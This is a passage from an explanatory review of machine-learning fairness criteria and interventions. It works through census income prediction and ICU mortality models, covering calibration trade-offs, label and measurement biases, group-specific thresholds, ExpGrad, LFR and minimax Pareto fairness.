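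The conflict also exists without any threshold. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average among people without it, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason takes two lines. Let s₁ and s₀ be those two averages and b the base rate. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

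b = b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀, and therefore b/(1 − b) = s₀/(1 − s₁)

If two groups have the same s₁ and s₀, they must also have the same b. The exception is perfect prediction, where s₀ is 0 and s₁ is 1, which makes the right-hand side undefined.

Researchers disagree about which criterion to give up. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, so there is no reason to equalise them for their own sake. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also argues that a group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better, either because the group includes more people without the outcome or, in some circumstances, because the predictions are worse.

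Adult's filters exclude people without work, which illustrates the second point. If 300 women with no earnings were added to the 1,000 in the first table, and the model correctly predicted a low income for all 300, the women's false positive rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.1%, even though the predictions for the original 1,000 would not change.

Chouldechova gives a reason to care about error rates. If everyone with a high-risk rating gets a longer sentence, the average extra sentence for people who would not have reoffended is proportional to their group's false positive rate. This argument depends on positive predictions being penalized. The income task has no such penalty, but a high predicted risk of death can count against a patient when hospitals ration intensive care.

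### Moving the income cut-off

In 1994, the median US income was $26,000, and an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile. It was at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that always predicts an income of $50,000 or less can therefore be right about nearly nine in ten people in either group. The table compares this baseline with the accuracy of a logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult.

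| | Approximate accuracy of always predicting "below $50,000" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |

The model is most accurate for Black people and women. Ding and colleagues call this untypical, since models often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups. However, the model improves on the baseline less for these two groups than for the population as a whole.

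"Retiring Adult" tests how much the income cut-off matters, using a reconstruction of Adult that contains each person's actual income. It moves the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trains a new gradient-boosted tree model at each step. Accuracy changes substantially, as do the gaps between men and women in the rate of positive predictions and in the miss rate.

They then applied three interventions to achieve demographic parity: learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data; a method that constrains the model during training; and post-processing with group-specific thresholds. Demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Equalising miss rates with the second and third methods also reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000. They did not use the first method to equalise miss rates because it would need to be modified to target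 them.

Accuracy probably falls more with a cut-off near the median because the groups' rates can differ more. In the made-up example, where 10% of women and 30% of men have a high income, the model predicts a high income for 9% of women and 26% of men, a difference of only 17 points. When about half of all people have the outcome, the difference can be much larger, and equalising the rates then requires changing more predictions, many of which will have been correct.

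The cut-off also changed how the criteria related to each other. With the in-training method set to demographic parity, the gap in miss rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. A researcher who tested only at a low cut-off might conclude that demographic parity does little harm to equal opportunity and miss the conflict that appears at high cut-offs. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had the outcome that the confidence intervals for miss rates became too wide to compare the methods meaningfully.

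The comparison between the methods is less certain because Ding and colleagues tuned the settings for learning fair representations at $50,000 and kept them for every other cut-off. That method's results at the other cut-offs may partly reflect unsuitable settings. The post-processing method is not affected in the same way, but it also reduced accuracy more near $25,000.

The results mean that the accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity on income predictions depends on the income cut-off, even for one method and one population. About 37% of the people in ACSIncome earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult, so a method's results on the two datasets can differ for this reason alone. The ACSIncome software lets researchers set another cut-off and check how much a result depends on it.

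### When most patients survive

Researchers choose which patients and which deaths to count, even though death has no cut-off they can move. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) audited a MIMIC-III cohort in which 13.2% of ICU stays ended in death in hospital, compared with 11.5% of all adult stays in the database. The model that van Schaik and colleagues monitored is built on eICU data, where 9% of stays end in death in hospital. The model's published rates imply that about 5.5% of stays had the outcome, presumably because it counts only deaths in the ICU.

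Accuracy is almost useless for an outcome this rare. In the test set of Röösli and colleagues, 11.6% of stays ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be 88.4% accurate. The benchmark model reached 89.6% accuracy and a respectable AUROC of 0.86, but predicted only 25.5% of the deaths. When Röösli and colleagues tested it on records from Stanford, its accuracy rose to 90.7% while the share of deaths it predicted fell to 18.6%. Accuracy could rise because a smaller share of the Stanford patients died.

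A low rate of positive predictions can also hide a group gap. The last factor in the identity is the share of deaths found, so a model that finds few deaths in any group will tend to have false positive rates near zero for every group. The rates then look almost equal, even though the model is of little use. By contrast, at the low threshold of 0.05 that van Schaik and colleagues used, their model missed only 14% of deaths but had a false positive rate of 17%. Its results imply that fewer than one in four of its predictions of death were correct.

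Death rates differ between groups too. In Röösli and colleagues' cohort, they ranged from 5.6% for patients aged 18 to 29 to 21.8% for those aged 90 or older. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the oldest patients would have a false positive rate 4.7 times that of the youngest. Few people would want to remove this gap, since age affects survival. By the same calculation, base rates alone create a smaller gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients (a ratio of 1.5, from death rates of 9.2% and 12.9%) than between men and women on the Adult income task (a ratio of 3.9).

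Comparisons between groups with similar death rates are especially informative because base rates cannot explain a performance gap between them. In the test set, the death rate was 8.3% for patients with private insurance and 8.5% for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The model was still distinctly worse at ranking Medicaid patients by risk. On MIMIC-IV, Meng and colleagues found that models tended to have a lower AUROC in groups with higher mortality. Changing the base rate alone does not change AUROC, so this pattern probably comes from differences between the patients, such as age and severity of illness.

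Small groups remain a problem even in a large database. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) divides a MIMIC-IV test set of 4,400 stays into 30 intersectional subgroups by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median subgroup had five deaths. One subgroup, Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid, had 106 patients and five deaths. The model missed three of those deaths, a miss rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 88%. If it had identified one more, the miss rate would have been 40%.

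### How neutral is death in hospital as a label?

Meng and colleagues count a patient as having died if the hospital's admissions table contains a time of death. A patient who goes to a hospice and dies there the next day therefore counts as a survivor. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, which also uses MIMIC-IV, lists this as a limitation because stroke patients who received only comfort care were likely to be discharged to a hospice.

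If groups use hospices at different rates, the label can create a gap in error rates by itself. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 120 are dying. In each group, a model predicts death for 80 of the dying patients and for 60 patients who recover, so its miss rate is 33% and its false positive rate is 6.8%. If 30 of the dying patients whom the model identified in the second group leave for a hospice, and their deaths are not counted, that group has 90 recorded deaths and the 30 correct predictions become false positives. The group's measured miss rate rises to 44% and its false positive rate to 9.9%, although the model is equally good at recognising dying patients in both groups.

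Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, faced a related problem when it began to publish hospitals' death rates. According to *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization*, officials worried that excluding all hospice patients would reward hospitals for enrolling high-risk patients early. From 2008, the published 30-day death rates excluded only patients who had entered hospice care before or on their first day in hospital. Counting deaths over a fixed period such as 30 days also avoids treating discharge as survival, but it requires reliable records of deaths outside the hospital.

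Limits on treatment also affect the label. A patient with a do-not-resuscitate order can die in a crisis that treatment would have let them survive, so the outcome partly reflects what the patient, the family and the doctors decided. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that, in eICU data, 94.4% of Black patients' stays and 90.3% of White patients' stays involved full treatment. A model trained on these outcomes may learn a higher risk for White patients partly because a larger share of them had limits on treatment.

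Hospital records can even be wrong about whether a patient died. A small UK audit, *Use of post-unit hospital deaths of ICU survivors as a quality indicator*, reviewed 60 patients who were recorded as having died in hospital after leaving the ICU. Seven of them had left the hospital alive. The audit covered one set of 796 admissions and only deaths after the ICU, so its 12% error rate should not be applied to MIMIC or eICU. Still, these errors are a reason to check the death labels before attributing a small gap to the model.

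### Severity scores that overestimate Black patients' risk

The inputs can also mean different things for different groups. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested existing severity scores on 166,751 patients, using APACHE IVa on eICU and a simpler score, OASIS, on MIMIC-III. For each group, they divided the number of deaths by the number the score predicted. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were right on average, and a ratio below 1 means they were too high.

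| Group | APACHE IVa, eICU | OASIS, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For every 100 deaths that APACHE IVa predicted among White patients, 76 occurred, compared with 67 among Black patients. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.89 in all four groups, with none at a consistent disadvantage. The scores ranked patients about equally well in each group but were calibrated differently, which a fairness study that reported only AUROC would have missed.

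In comparisons between hospitals, a unit with many Black patients will therefore appear to perform better than an equally good unit with mostly White patients. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that some patients have abnormal measurements even in their usual state of health, so the score treats a chronic condition as a sign of acute illness. They think it unlikely that Black and Hispanic patients received better care. All the scores predicted too many deaths overall, perhaps because care had improved since they were developed, but an equal improvement for everyone would not explain the differences between groups.

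Miller and colleagues studied SOFA, a score that several US states planned to use to ration intensive care in an emergency. It gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. They analysed 111,885 ICU stays by Black and White patients in eICU. Under one plan, patients with fewer than six points had the highest priority. Among them, 2.7% of Black patients' stays and 3.8% of White patients' stays ended in death. Raising the threshold for Black patients by two points roughly equalised the odds of death among those who qualified. Judged by this adjustment, the plan would have wrongly denied priority in up to 15.6% of Black patients' stays during a severe shortage.

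Part of the difference seems to come from the kidney component. It uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood whose average level is higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function. Black patients had lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score. Age may also contribute, since Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA ignores age. But the difference persisted after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and among patients without treatment limits. The error in the blood-clotting component ran in the opposite direction, so no single correction for race would fix every part of the score.

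*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* notes that such findings have led some researchers to propose a modified SOFA. In fairness experiments on MIMIC and eICU, a model that takes severity scores as inputs may inherit these errors. A model trained on the raw measurements can learn a different relationship for each group, but only if it has information about group membership or other variables that explain the difference.

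### Uneven measurement

Sometimes a measuring device is less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and it can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within five minutes of them. The data covered 87,971 hospital encounters from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU and two Atlanta health systems.

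Hidden hypoxemia here means an oximeter reading of at least 88% when the blood test showed a level below 88%. It occurred in 6.8% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients. Among White patients, 26% of those with hidden hypoxemia died, compared with 15% of those without it. Among Black patients, the rates were 21% and 15%. A mortality model that relies on the oximeter therefore lacks a warning sign more often for Black patients, which adds noise for that group in the sense used in the previous section.

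A model could use the blood test instead, but staff order it more often for some groups than for others. They ordered it in 5.6% of White patients' encounters, 3.4% of Asian patients', 2.8% of Black patients' and 1.9% of Hispanic patients'. These shares include many encounters outside intensive care, so the difference among ICU patients may be smaller. After the first test, the groups had further tests at similar rates. The unequal testing also complicates the estimate of hidden hypoxemia, which researchers can detect only in patients who had the test. If Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get one, some of the difference in hidden hypoxemia between the two groups could reflect how sick the tested patients were.

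A later systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden hypoxemia is likely more common among Black patients, but found too little evidence to conclude firmly whether the clinical harm differs by race.

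## Equalising decisions across groups in census income models

Ding and colleagues also applied the three interventions from their cut-off experiment to ACSIncome, aiming for demographic parity between Black and White people. The simplest intervention, a separate decision threshold for each group, nearly achieved it. They suspected that no method would do better on their data, and two later studies are relevant to that question.

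### Before training: LFR

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced LFR, a method that replaces each person's record with a blend of a few typical records, or prototypes.

A prototype is an invented record with the same columns as the data. For a person x, the method measures the distance d to each prototype v and turns the distances into weights that add up to 1:

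weight of prototype k = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Someone at distance 1 from one prototype and distance 2 from another gets weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The person's new record is the weighted average of the prototypes. The distance can also count some columns more heavily than others, as Park explains in *Fairness in Learning 2*.

Training then moves the prototypes to reduce the sum of three penalties: for differences between the new records and the originals, for wrong income predictions, and for differences between the groups' average weights on a prototype. Ding and colleagues used ten prototypes and multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 and 2 respectively. They then trained gradient-boosted trees on the new records.

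The third penalty does not guarantee demographic parity. If the average weights are equal, a score that adds up the weights has the same average in both groups, but the shares above a threshold can still differ. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5, everyone in the first group gets a positive prediction and only half of the second group does.

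### During training: ExpGrad

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned the problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which some errors cost more than others. Their method, ExpGrad (short for exponentiated gradient), works like this for demographic parity:

1. Train a model in the usual way, with a cost of 1 for every error.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
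3. Add a surcharge to positive predictions for groups whose rate is too high, and a discount for groups whose rate is too low. The more a gap has accumulated over the rounds so far, the faster its surcharge grows.
4. Train a new model with these costs and go back to step 2. Stop when neither a different model nor different surcharges would improve the balance of error and gap by more than a set tolerance.

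The method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each prediction. If one model favours men by 4 points and another favours women by 2, using the first a third of the time leaves no gap on average. Agarwal and colleagues allow this randomness because it can give a better combination of accuracy and parity than any single model. They also offer a version that tries a grid of penalties and returns one fixed model.

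With two groups, the surcharges must cancel out when weighted by group size. If group A is 75% of the population and has a surcharge of 0.1, group B gets a discount of 0.3. For a person with probability p of a high income, a positive prediction then has an expected cost of (1 − p) plus the surcharge, and a negative one has an expected cost of p. The positive prediction is cheaper if

p > (1 + surcharge)/2

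which means above 0.55 in group A and above 0.35 in group B. These are the same thresholds as in the formula by Sharma and colleagues, with λ = 0.075. So if the model can see group membership and fits the data well, each round of ExpGrad does the same thing as setting a separate threshold for each group. If it can't see group membership, it has to approximate those thresholds through features that differ between the groups.

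### After training: group-specific thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model alone and change only the score at which it predicts the outcome. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated and each of two groups has 100 people:

| Predicted probability of a high income | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
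| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the model predicts a high income for 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 adds the 20 people who score 0.4, so both groups have 50 high-income predictions. Of those 20, eight have a high income and 12 don't. The change corrects eight errors and introduces 12, so total errors rise from 44 to 48 and accuracy falls from 78% to 76%.

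Lowering the threshold adds 20 positive predictions in group B with the fewest extra errors on average, because itxswitches the people with the highest probabilities among those predicted negative. Switching the prediction for a person with a probability p below 0.5 adds 1 − 2p errors on average, which is 0.2 at a probability of 0.4 and 0.8 at a probability of 0.1.

Demographic parity reverses the gap in miss rates here. With the common threshold, the model misses 22% of high earners in group A and 38% in group B. With the lower threshold, it misses 15% of high earners in group B. Group B's false positive rate rises from 14% to 32%, compared with 22% in group A.

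Equalized odds is harder to reach, because one threshold per group usually can't match two error rates at once. The model in the example separates high from low earners less well in group B. When it finds 78% of high earners in each group, its lowest possible false positive rate is 22% in group A and 26% in group B. Matching these rates requires deliberately making the predictions for group A worse. One way is to ignore the score for about 7.5% of group A and give each of those people a 78% chance of a positive prediction. Group B needs randomness too, because its target rates fall between those of two thresholds, so about 69% of the people in group B who score 0.4 would get a positive prediction.

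For a model that outputs only yes or no, *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes the correction as a set of coin flips. The corrected model predicts yes with a probability that depends on the person's group and the original prediction, so two groups require four probabilities. Hardt and colleagues find the best four by linear programming. They also show that with continuous scores, equalising miss rates alone requires only one fixed threshold per group and no coin flips.

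### The national results

Ding and colleagues applied the methods to a gradient-boosted model with only five trees. In the table, the gap is the share of White people with a positive prediction minus the same share for Black people. For the last two columns, they trained a separate model in each state, applied the intervention to it, and then pooled the results.

| | Accuracy, one national model | Gap, one national model | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
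|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Nationally, the thresholds removed almost the whole gap but added 25 errors per 1,000 people. LFR added 30 errors per 1,000 and removed only about one point of the gap. The margins of error are 0.3 points or less, so chance does not explain the difference between the methods. Ding and colleagues charted ExpGrad's results by state and year but gave no national figure.

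LFR's poor result may be partly due to its settings, which Ding and colleagues copied from a tutorial for Adult, so they were not chosen for ACSIncome. Later experiments with 50 random settings per model type produced LFR models with small gaps in error rates, but their accuracy was far lower. Better settings would therefore probably have reduced the gap in error rates further without making LFR competitive.

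Working state by state improved accuracy by about one point, with or without thresholds. The thresholds lowered accuracy by about the same amount either way, 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 points by state, so the improvement came from better models. Training a separate model for each state in effect adds the state of residence to the ten features, and the same job can pay very differently in different states.

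Whether to equalise rates nationally or within each state is also a choice about fairness. A national threshold can equalise the national rates while Black people receive positive predictions less often than White people in one state and more often in another. Equal rates within every state don't guarantee equal national rates either, because Black and White people are spread differently across the states. This may be why the state-by-state thresholds left a small gap in favour of Black people.

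### Other states and later years

Thresholds reduced accuracy by anywhere from less than 1% to nearly 5%, depending on the state. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and barely changed it in others. In Hawaii, it had no visible effect on accuracy or the gap. When Ding and colleagues aimed for equal miss rates instead, none of the three methods made a visible difference in Maine.

Group size probably accounts for some of this variation. If a group makes up 1% of a state's workers and its rate of positive predictions is 20 points too low, correcting that rate changes the predictions for 0.2% of all workers, so accuracy can't fall by more than 0.2 points. If the group makes up 30% of workers, the same correction changes the predictions for 6% of all workers and can lower accuracy by up to six points. A small accuracy loss in one state therefore doesn't mean the loss will be small in another.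 The loss also depends on the income cut-off, as the previous section explained.

Ding and colleagues trained models on data from California, Texas, Indiana and New York, equalised the rates across groups in each model's training state, and tested each model on the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap between groups both varied substantially, and parity in the training state often did not hold in the others.

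The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second state has the same group A, but its group B has 20 people instead of 10 with a score of 0.9, and 40 instead of 50 with a score of 0.1. The thresholds that produced 50 positive predictions in each group would now produce 50 in group A and 60 in group B. This gap appears even though nothing is wrong with the second state's scores, because the thresholds were matched to the groups' score distributions in the first state.

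The methods held up much better over time. Ding and colleagues trained national models on 2014 data and tested them on every year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the gap in positive predictions stayed essentially constant, with or without any of the three interventions. A model that had demographic parity in 2014 still had it in 2018, and equal miss rates were similarly stable.

Ding and colleagues left open why the gap was more stable over time than across states. The test covered only four years and used data from the whole country, where local changes can average out, so it does not show that a threshold set in one state would remain suitable there, or that the gap would stay stable through a recession.

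### The conjecture and the argument for it

Ding and colleagues conjectured that, on their datasets, no method for reaching demographic parity or equal error rates outperforms adjusting the thresholds of the best known unconstrained model. They believed that well-tuned tree models come close to the lowest possible error on this kind of data. If so, a proof by Hardt and colleagues implies that adjusting the thresholds is close to optimal.

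The proof starts with a perfect score, which gives each person's true probability of the outcome given all recorded features and group membership. For any classifier that meets the fairness criterion, the proof replaces each person's prediction with the one the classifier makes for a randomly chosen person from the same group with the same score. Both people have the same chance of the outcome, so the replacement changes neither the group's error rates nor its rate of positive predictions. The new classifier is as accurate and fair as the original but uses only the score and the group. Therefore, no classifier that meets the criterion can be more accurate than the best one that uses only the score and the group.

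This rule should be a threshold on the chance of a high income. If a rule rejects someone with a 60% chance and accepts someone from the same group with a 40% chance, swapping their predictions keeps the group's acceptance rate the same and removes 0.4 errors on average. Repeating such swaps eventually leaves only a threshold. This argument covers demographic parity. For equalized odds, the best rule may have to choose at random between two thresholds.

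Real scores are not perfect, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from using an imperfect one:

loss with the model's score ≤ lowest possible fair loss + 2√2 × D

Researchers find D by comparing the share of people above a threshold under the model's score with the share under the perfect score, separately for people with and without the outcome in each group. D is the largest difference at any threshold. The guarantee is loose, because even when D is 0.01, the bound allows almost three additional errors per 100 predictions, more than the thresholds added in the national experiment. Theory alone therefore can't rule out a better method on ACSIncome, so researchers have to test for one.

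Some earlier results favoured other methods. When Agarwal and colleagues tested ExpGrad on Adult and three other datasets, thresholds reduced the gaps to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than ExpGrad made at a similar gap. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, for equalized odds, building the constraint into training generally works better than correcting a model afterwards, and never works worse, if the training uses all features.

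*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives an extreme example in which group membership predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature. The most accurate yes-or-no model may then predict yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other. Correcting that output to satisfy equalized odds leaves only a constant prediction, even though a model that used the other feature would have been accurate and fair.

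This example doesn't contradict the proof by Hardt and colleagues. The yes-or-no output discards the information in the other feature, whereas a perfect probability score would keep it. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* also shows that a correction can fall short when the type of model is too limited to represent the true probabilities. Whether this matters in practice depends on how much information models trained on census data lose.

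### A test with 11,000 models

André Cruz and Moritz Hardt studied that question in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt had helped invent the threshold method and co-written the conjecture, so he was testing his own earlier work, but the code and detailed results are public.

Earlier comparisons might have been unfair to thresholds for two reasons. First, a rival method may start from a better underlying model, which makes it more accurate for reasons unrelated to fairness. Second, researchers usually set thresholds to remove the gap completely, while most rival methods leave some of it. A method that leaves a larger gap can be more accurate.

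To address the first problem, they took each finished model and chose new thresholds that maximised accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good a model's scores are once the fairness constraint is removed. To address the second, they wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap, which let them compare methods at the same gap.

They used four ordinary model types: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with LFR, ExpGrad, the grid version of ExpGrad, and a method that removes correlations between the features and the protected attribute. They also included FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting. They trained each of the resulting 20 combinations 50 times with random settings, for 1,000 models per experiment.

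Five of the 11 experiments used the census tasks with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and other), five used the same tasks with only White and Black people, and one used a medical survey. In each, the researchers selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, adjusted its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps, and compared it with all 1,000 original models on new data. They measured the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the miss rate or the false positive rate.

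No model beat the adjusted one at any gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. On ACSIncome, the selected model was an ordinary gradient-boosted one. Before adjustment, its gap was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two. ExpGrad and FairGBM were the best of the other methods, but ExpGrad took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary gradient-boosted model. None of the LFR models came close to being competitive.

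Unprocessing also suggested why the competing methods did no better. On ACSIncome, once ExpGrad and FairGBM models were given new thresholds chosen for accuracy alone, their accuracy and gaps between groups largely overlapped with those of ordinary models. The underlying scores were nearly interchangeable, and the methods differed mainly in their thresholds. This fits the calculation above, in which ExpGrad's penalties act as thresholds.

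Fairness methods can still improve a model. On three of the five tasks with four groups, though not on ACSIncome, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt still got the best trade-offs on those three tasks with thresholds, which they applied to that model's scores. They suggest that the scores may be more accurate because some fairness methods train for longer.

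The experiments compared the methods on equalized odds but not on demographic parity, the criterion in the national results above, so they tested only half of the conjecture.

### The trade-off on Adult in 2026

Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that the best combinations of usefulness to the decision maker and a single fairness measure come from applying a fixed threshold for each group to the true probabilities. The proof extends the exchange argument to a broad class of measures, including demographic parity and equal miss rates, and to rules that narrow a gap without closing it. It doesn't cover equalized odds, which requires two measures at once.

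They illustrated the result on Adult with a logistic regression trained on 5,000 people, without the protected attribute as a feature. They tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on 40,222 other people and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both accuracy and the gap in positive predictions. They compared these with PF-SMG, an algorithm by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente that searches during training for good combinations of accuracy and parity.

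The thresholds were clearly better over the whole range, but the comparison was not entirely equal, since only the threshold rules used group membership to make decisions. Wilms and Heitz point out that this can't be the only reason for the gap, because PF-SMG was also less accurate where fairness played no role and the best rule was the same threshold for both groups. Part of PF-SMG's disadvantage therefore came from a weaker classifier, which also made the comparison less equal. Unprocessing would have separated the effect of the weaker classifier from that of using group membership. The comparison also included only one other method, and Wilms and Heitz chose their threshold pairs on the same people they used to report the results, although with so many people this should matter little.

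PF-SMG lost the comparison, but it had learned to imitate group-specific thresholds without access to anyone's group. At a gap of five points, it accepted people from one group at lower probabilities than people from the other, though with a blurred boundary rather than a sharp one. This is easy on Adult if the attribute is sex, because the relationship column distinguishes husbands from wives. Wilms and Heitz expect other methods to behave the same way, but call their observation anecdotal.

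### What the threshold method needs

The case for thresholds depends on scores that are close to the true probabilities. Census data suit the method because they have many rows and few features, and tree models handle such tables well. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Their medical survey had only 49,075 people, and although thresholds matched or beat every other method tested there too, the confidence intervals were wide. They note that scores from smaller datasets may be further from optimal and hope others will investigate when the method stops working.

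Every method that equalises rates is less reliable for small groups. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gap ExpGrad leaves on new data typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people from each group in the training set. For equalized odds, the gap depends on the number of people in the group with each outcome. Thresholds have the same problem, since setting them requires estimating each group's rates first.

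Thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the time of the prediction. The census datasets always record race and sex, but a real decision maker may not know them, and the law may forbid using them. ExpGrad needs group membership only for training, which is its main practical advantage over thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute to make the comparison fair, so their experiments did not measure how much performance ExpGrad loses when it predicts without it.

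### Would such corrections be acceptable in a hospital?

In intensive care, the same corrections could give two patients with identical records different predictions because of a coin flip, or trigger an alert at a 40% risk of death for a patient of one race but not of another. Equalized odds could also require levelling down, as it did for group A in the worked example. A clinician could reasonably refuse to use such a score.

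*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) proposes reducing gaps between groups in medical models as far as possible without unnecessary harm to any group. Applying the method of Hardt and colleagues to ICU mortality models reduced accuracy gaps further but lowered overall performance. The paper therefore recommends that method only as an additional step when a policy requires a smaller gap.

The coin flips are the easier part of the objection to answer. A hospital that wants to equalise only miss rates, or only rates of positive predictions, can use fixed thresholds. If it wants equalized odds, it can permit a small gap between groups. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a five-point gap made randomness unnecessary. Switching to ExpGrad would keep the randomness, because its standard version picks a model at random for each prediction. The grid version is deterministic and performed almost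 as well on new data, but it becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups, it would have to search three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues also defend the deliberate loss of accuracy. Under equalized odds, the model can perform no better for any group than for the group it predicts worst, so whoever runs it has a reason to collect better data on that group. This works best if the errors hurt the decision maker, as when a lender loses money on bad loans. In a hospital, patients would suffer much of the harm until the better data arrived.

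Using different thresholds for different groups is harder to defend, and the thresholds still differ even if a small gap between groups is allowed. Wilms and Heitz argue that avoiding explicit thresholds may only hide the practice, since a model trained for parity can learn to treat groups differently without being told which group each person belongs to. They ask whether the law should treat such a model as discriminatory too.

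They also show that some fairness measures can lead to a rule that no doctor would accept. In a simulation that could describe a treatment, a positive decision helped people who had the outcome and harmed those who didn't, and the aim was to equalise the average benefit between two groups. When only a small gap in average benefit was allowed, the best rule selected the people in one group who were least likely to have the outcome. Treating patients whom the treatment would probably harm was the most efficient way to bring that group's average close to the other's.

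The score's calibration in each group also affects whether a group-specific threshold is unfair to individuals. If the score overestimates one group's risk, as SOFA does for Black patients, a common threshold already treats people with equal risks differently.

A hospital can check a score's calibration against its own records, but it can't settle every dispute about the score that way. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which the score, the outcomes and the groups have the same joint distribution, so the correction for equalized odds is also the same. In the first, the score adds points for group membership itself, while in the second it uses only a measurement that directly affects the outcome and happens to differ between the groups. The correction therefore removes a form of profiling in the first situation but subtracts points from people because of their group in the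 second. To know which of these it is doing, a hospital needs medical knowledge about why the measurement differs.

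## Minimising the error of the worst-served group

An alternative to equalising error rates, which can require levelling down, is to minimise the error of the worst-served group and accept extra errors in other groups only where that lowers it. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) built a training method for this and tested it on both Adult and MIMIC-III. The method changed the ICU model substantially but barely changed the income model, mainly because of how they defined the ICU groups.

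### Which model counts as fairest

Martinez and colleagues treat a model's average loss on each group, called the group's risk, as a separate objective. One model dominates another if it has a lower risk for at least one group and no higher risk for any other. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. The method picks the model on this front whose highest group risk is lowest.

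Suppose a researcher can choose between four models with these error rates:

| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 12% | 21% |

Model 1 dominates model 4, and model 2 dominates model 3, so only models 1 and 2 are on the front. The method picks model 2, because its worst error rate is 18% and model 1's is 20%. Model 3 has no gap, but it makes four more errors per hundred people in group A than model 2 does, without helping anyone in group B. Martinez and colleagues call this unnecessary harm.

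A model that gives every group the same risk cannot have a lower risk than the minimax model for any group. If that shared risk is c, the minimax model's highest group risk is at most c, so no group's risk exceeds c. A policymaker who requires equal risks can therefore start from the minimax model and raise the risk for the better-served groups until all risks are equal.

### How APStar finds the weights

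To reach a particular point on the front, one trains a single model h on a weighted sum of the group risks:

minimise μ₁r₁(h) + μ₂r₂(h) + …, where the weights μ are positive and add up to 1

Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data, while sampling every group equally often gives the groups equal weights. Any choice of positive weights gives a model on the front. Every point on the front also corresponds to some set of weights if the loss is convex and a mixture of two allowed models is also an allowed model. These conditions roughly hold for large neural networks but not for logistic regression, where the search can miss the best model.

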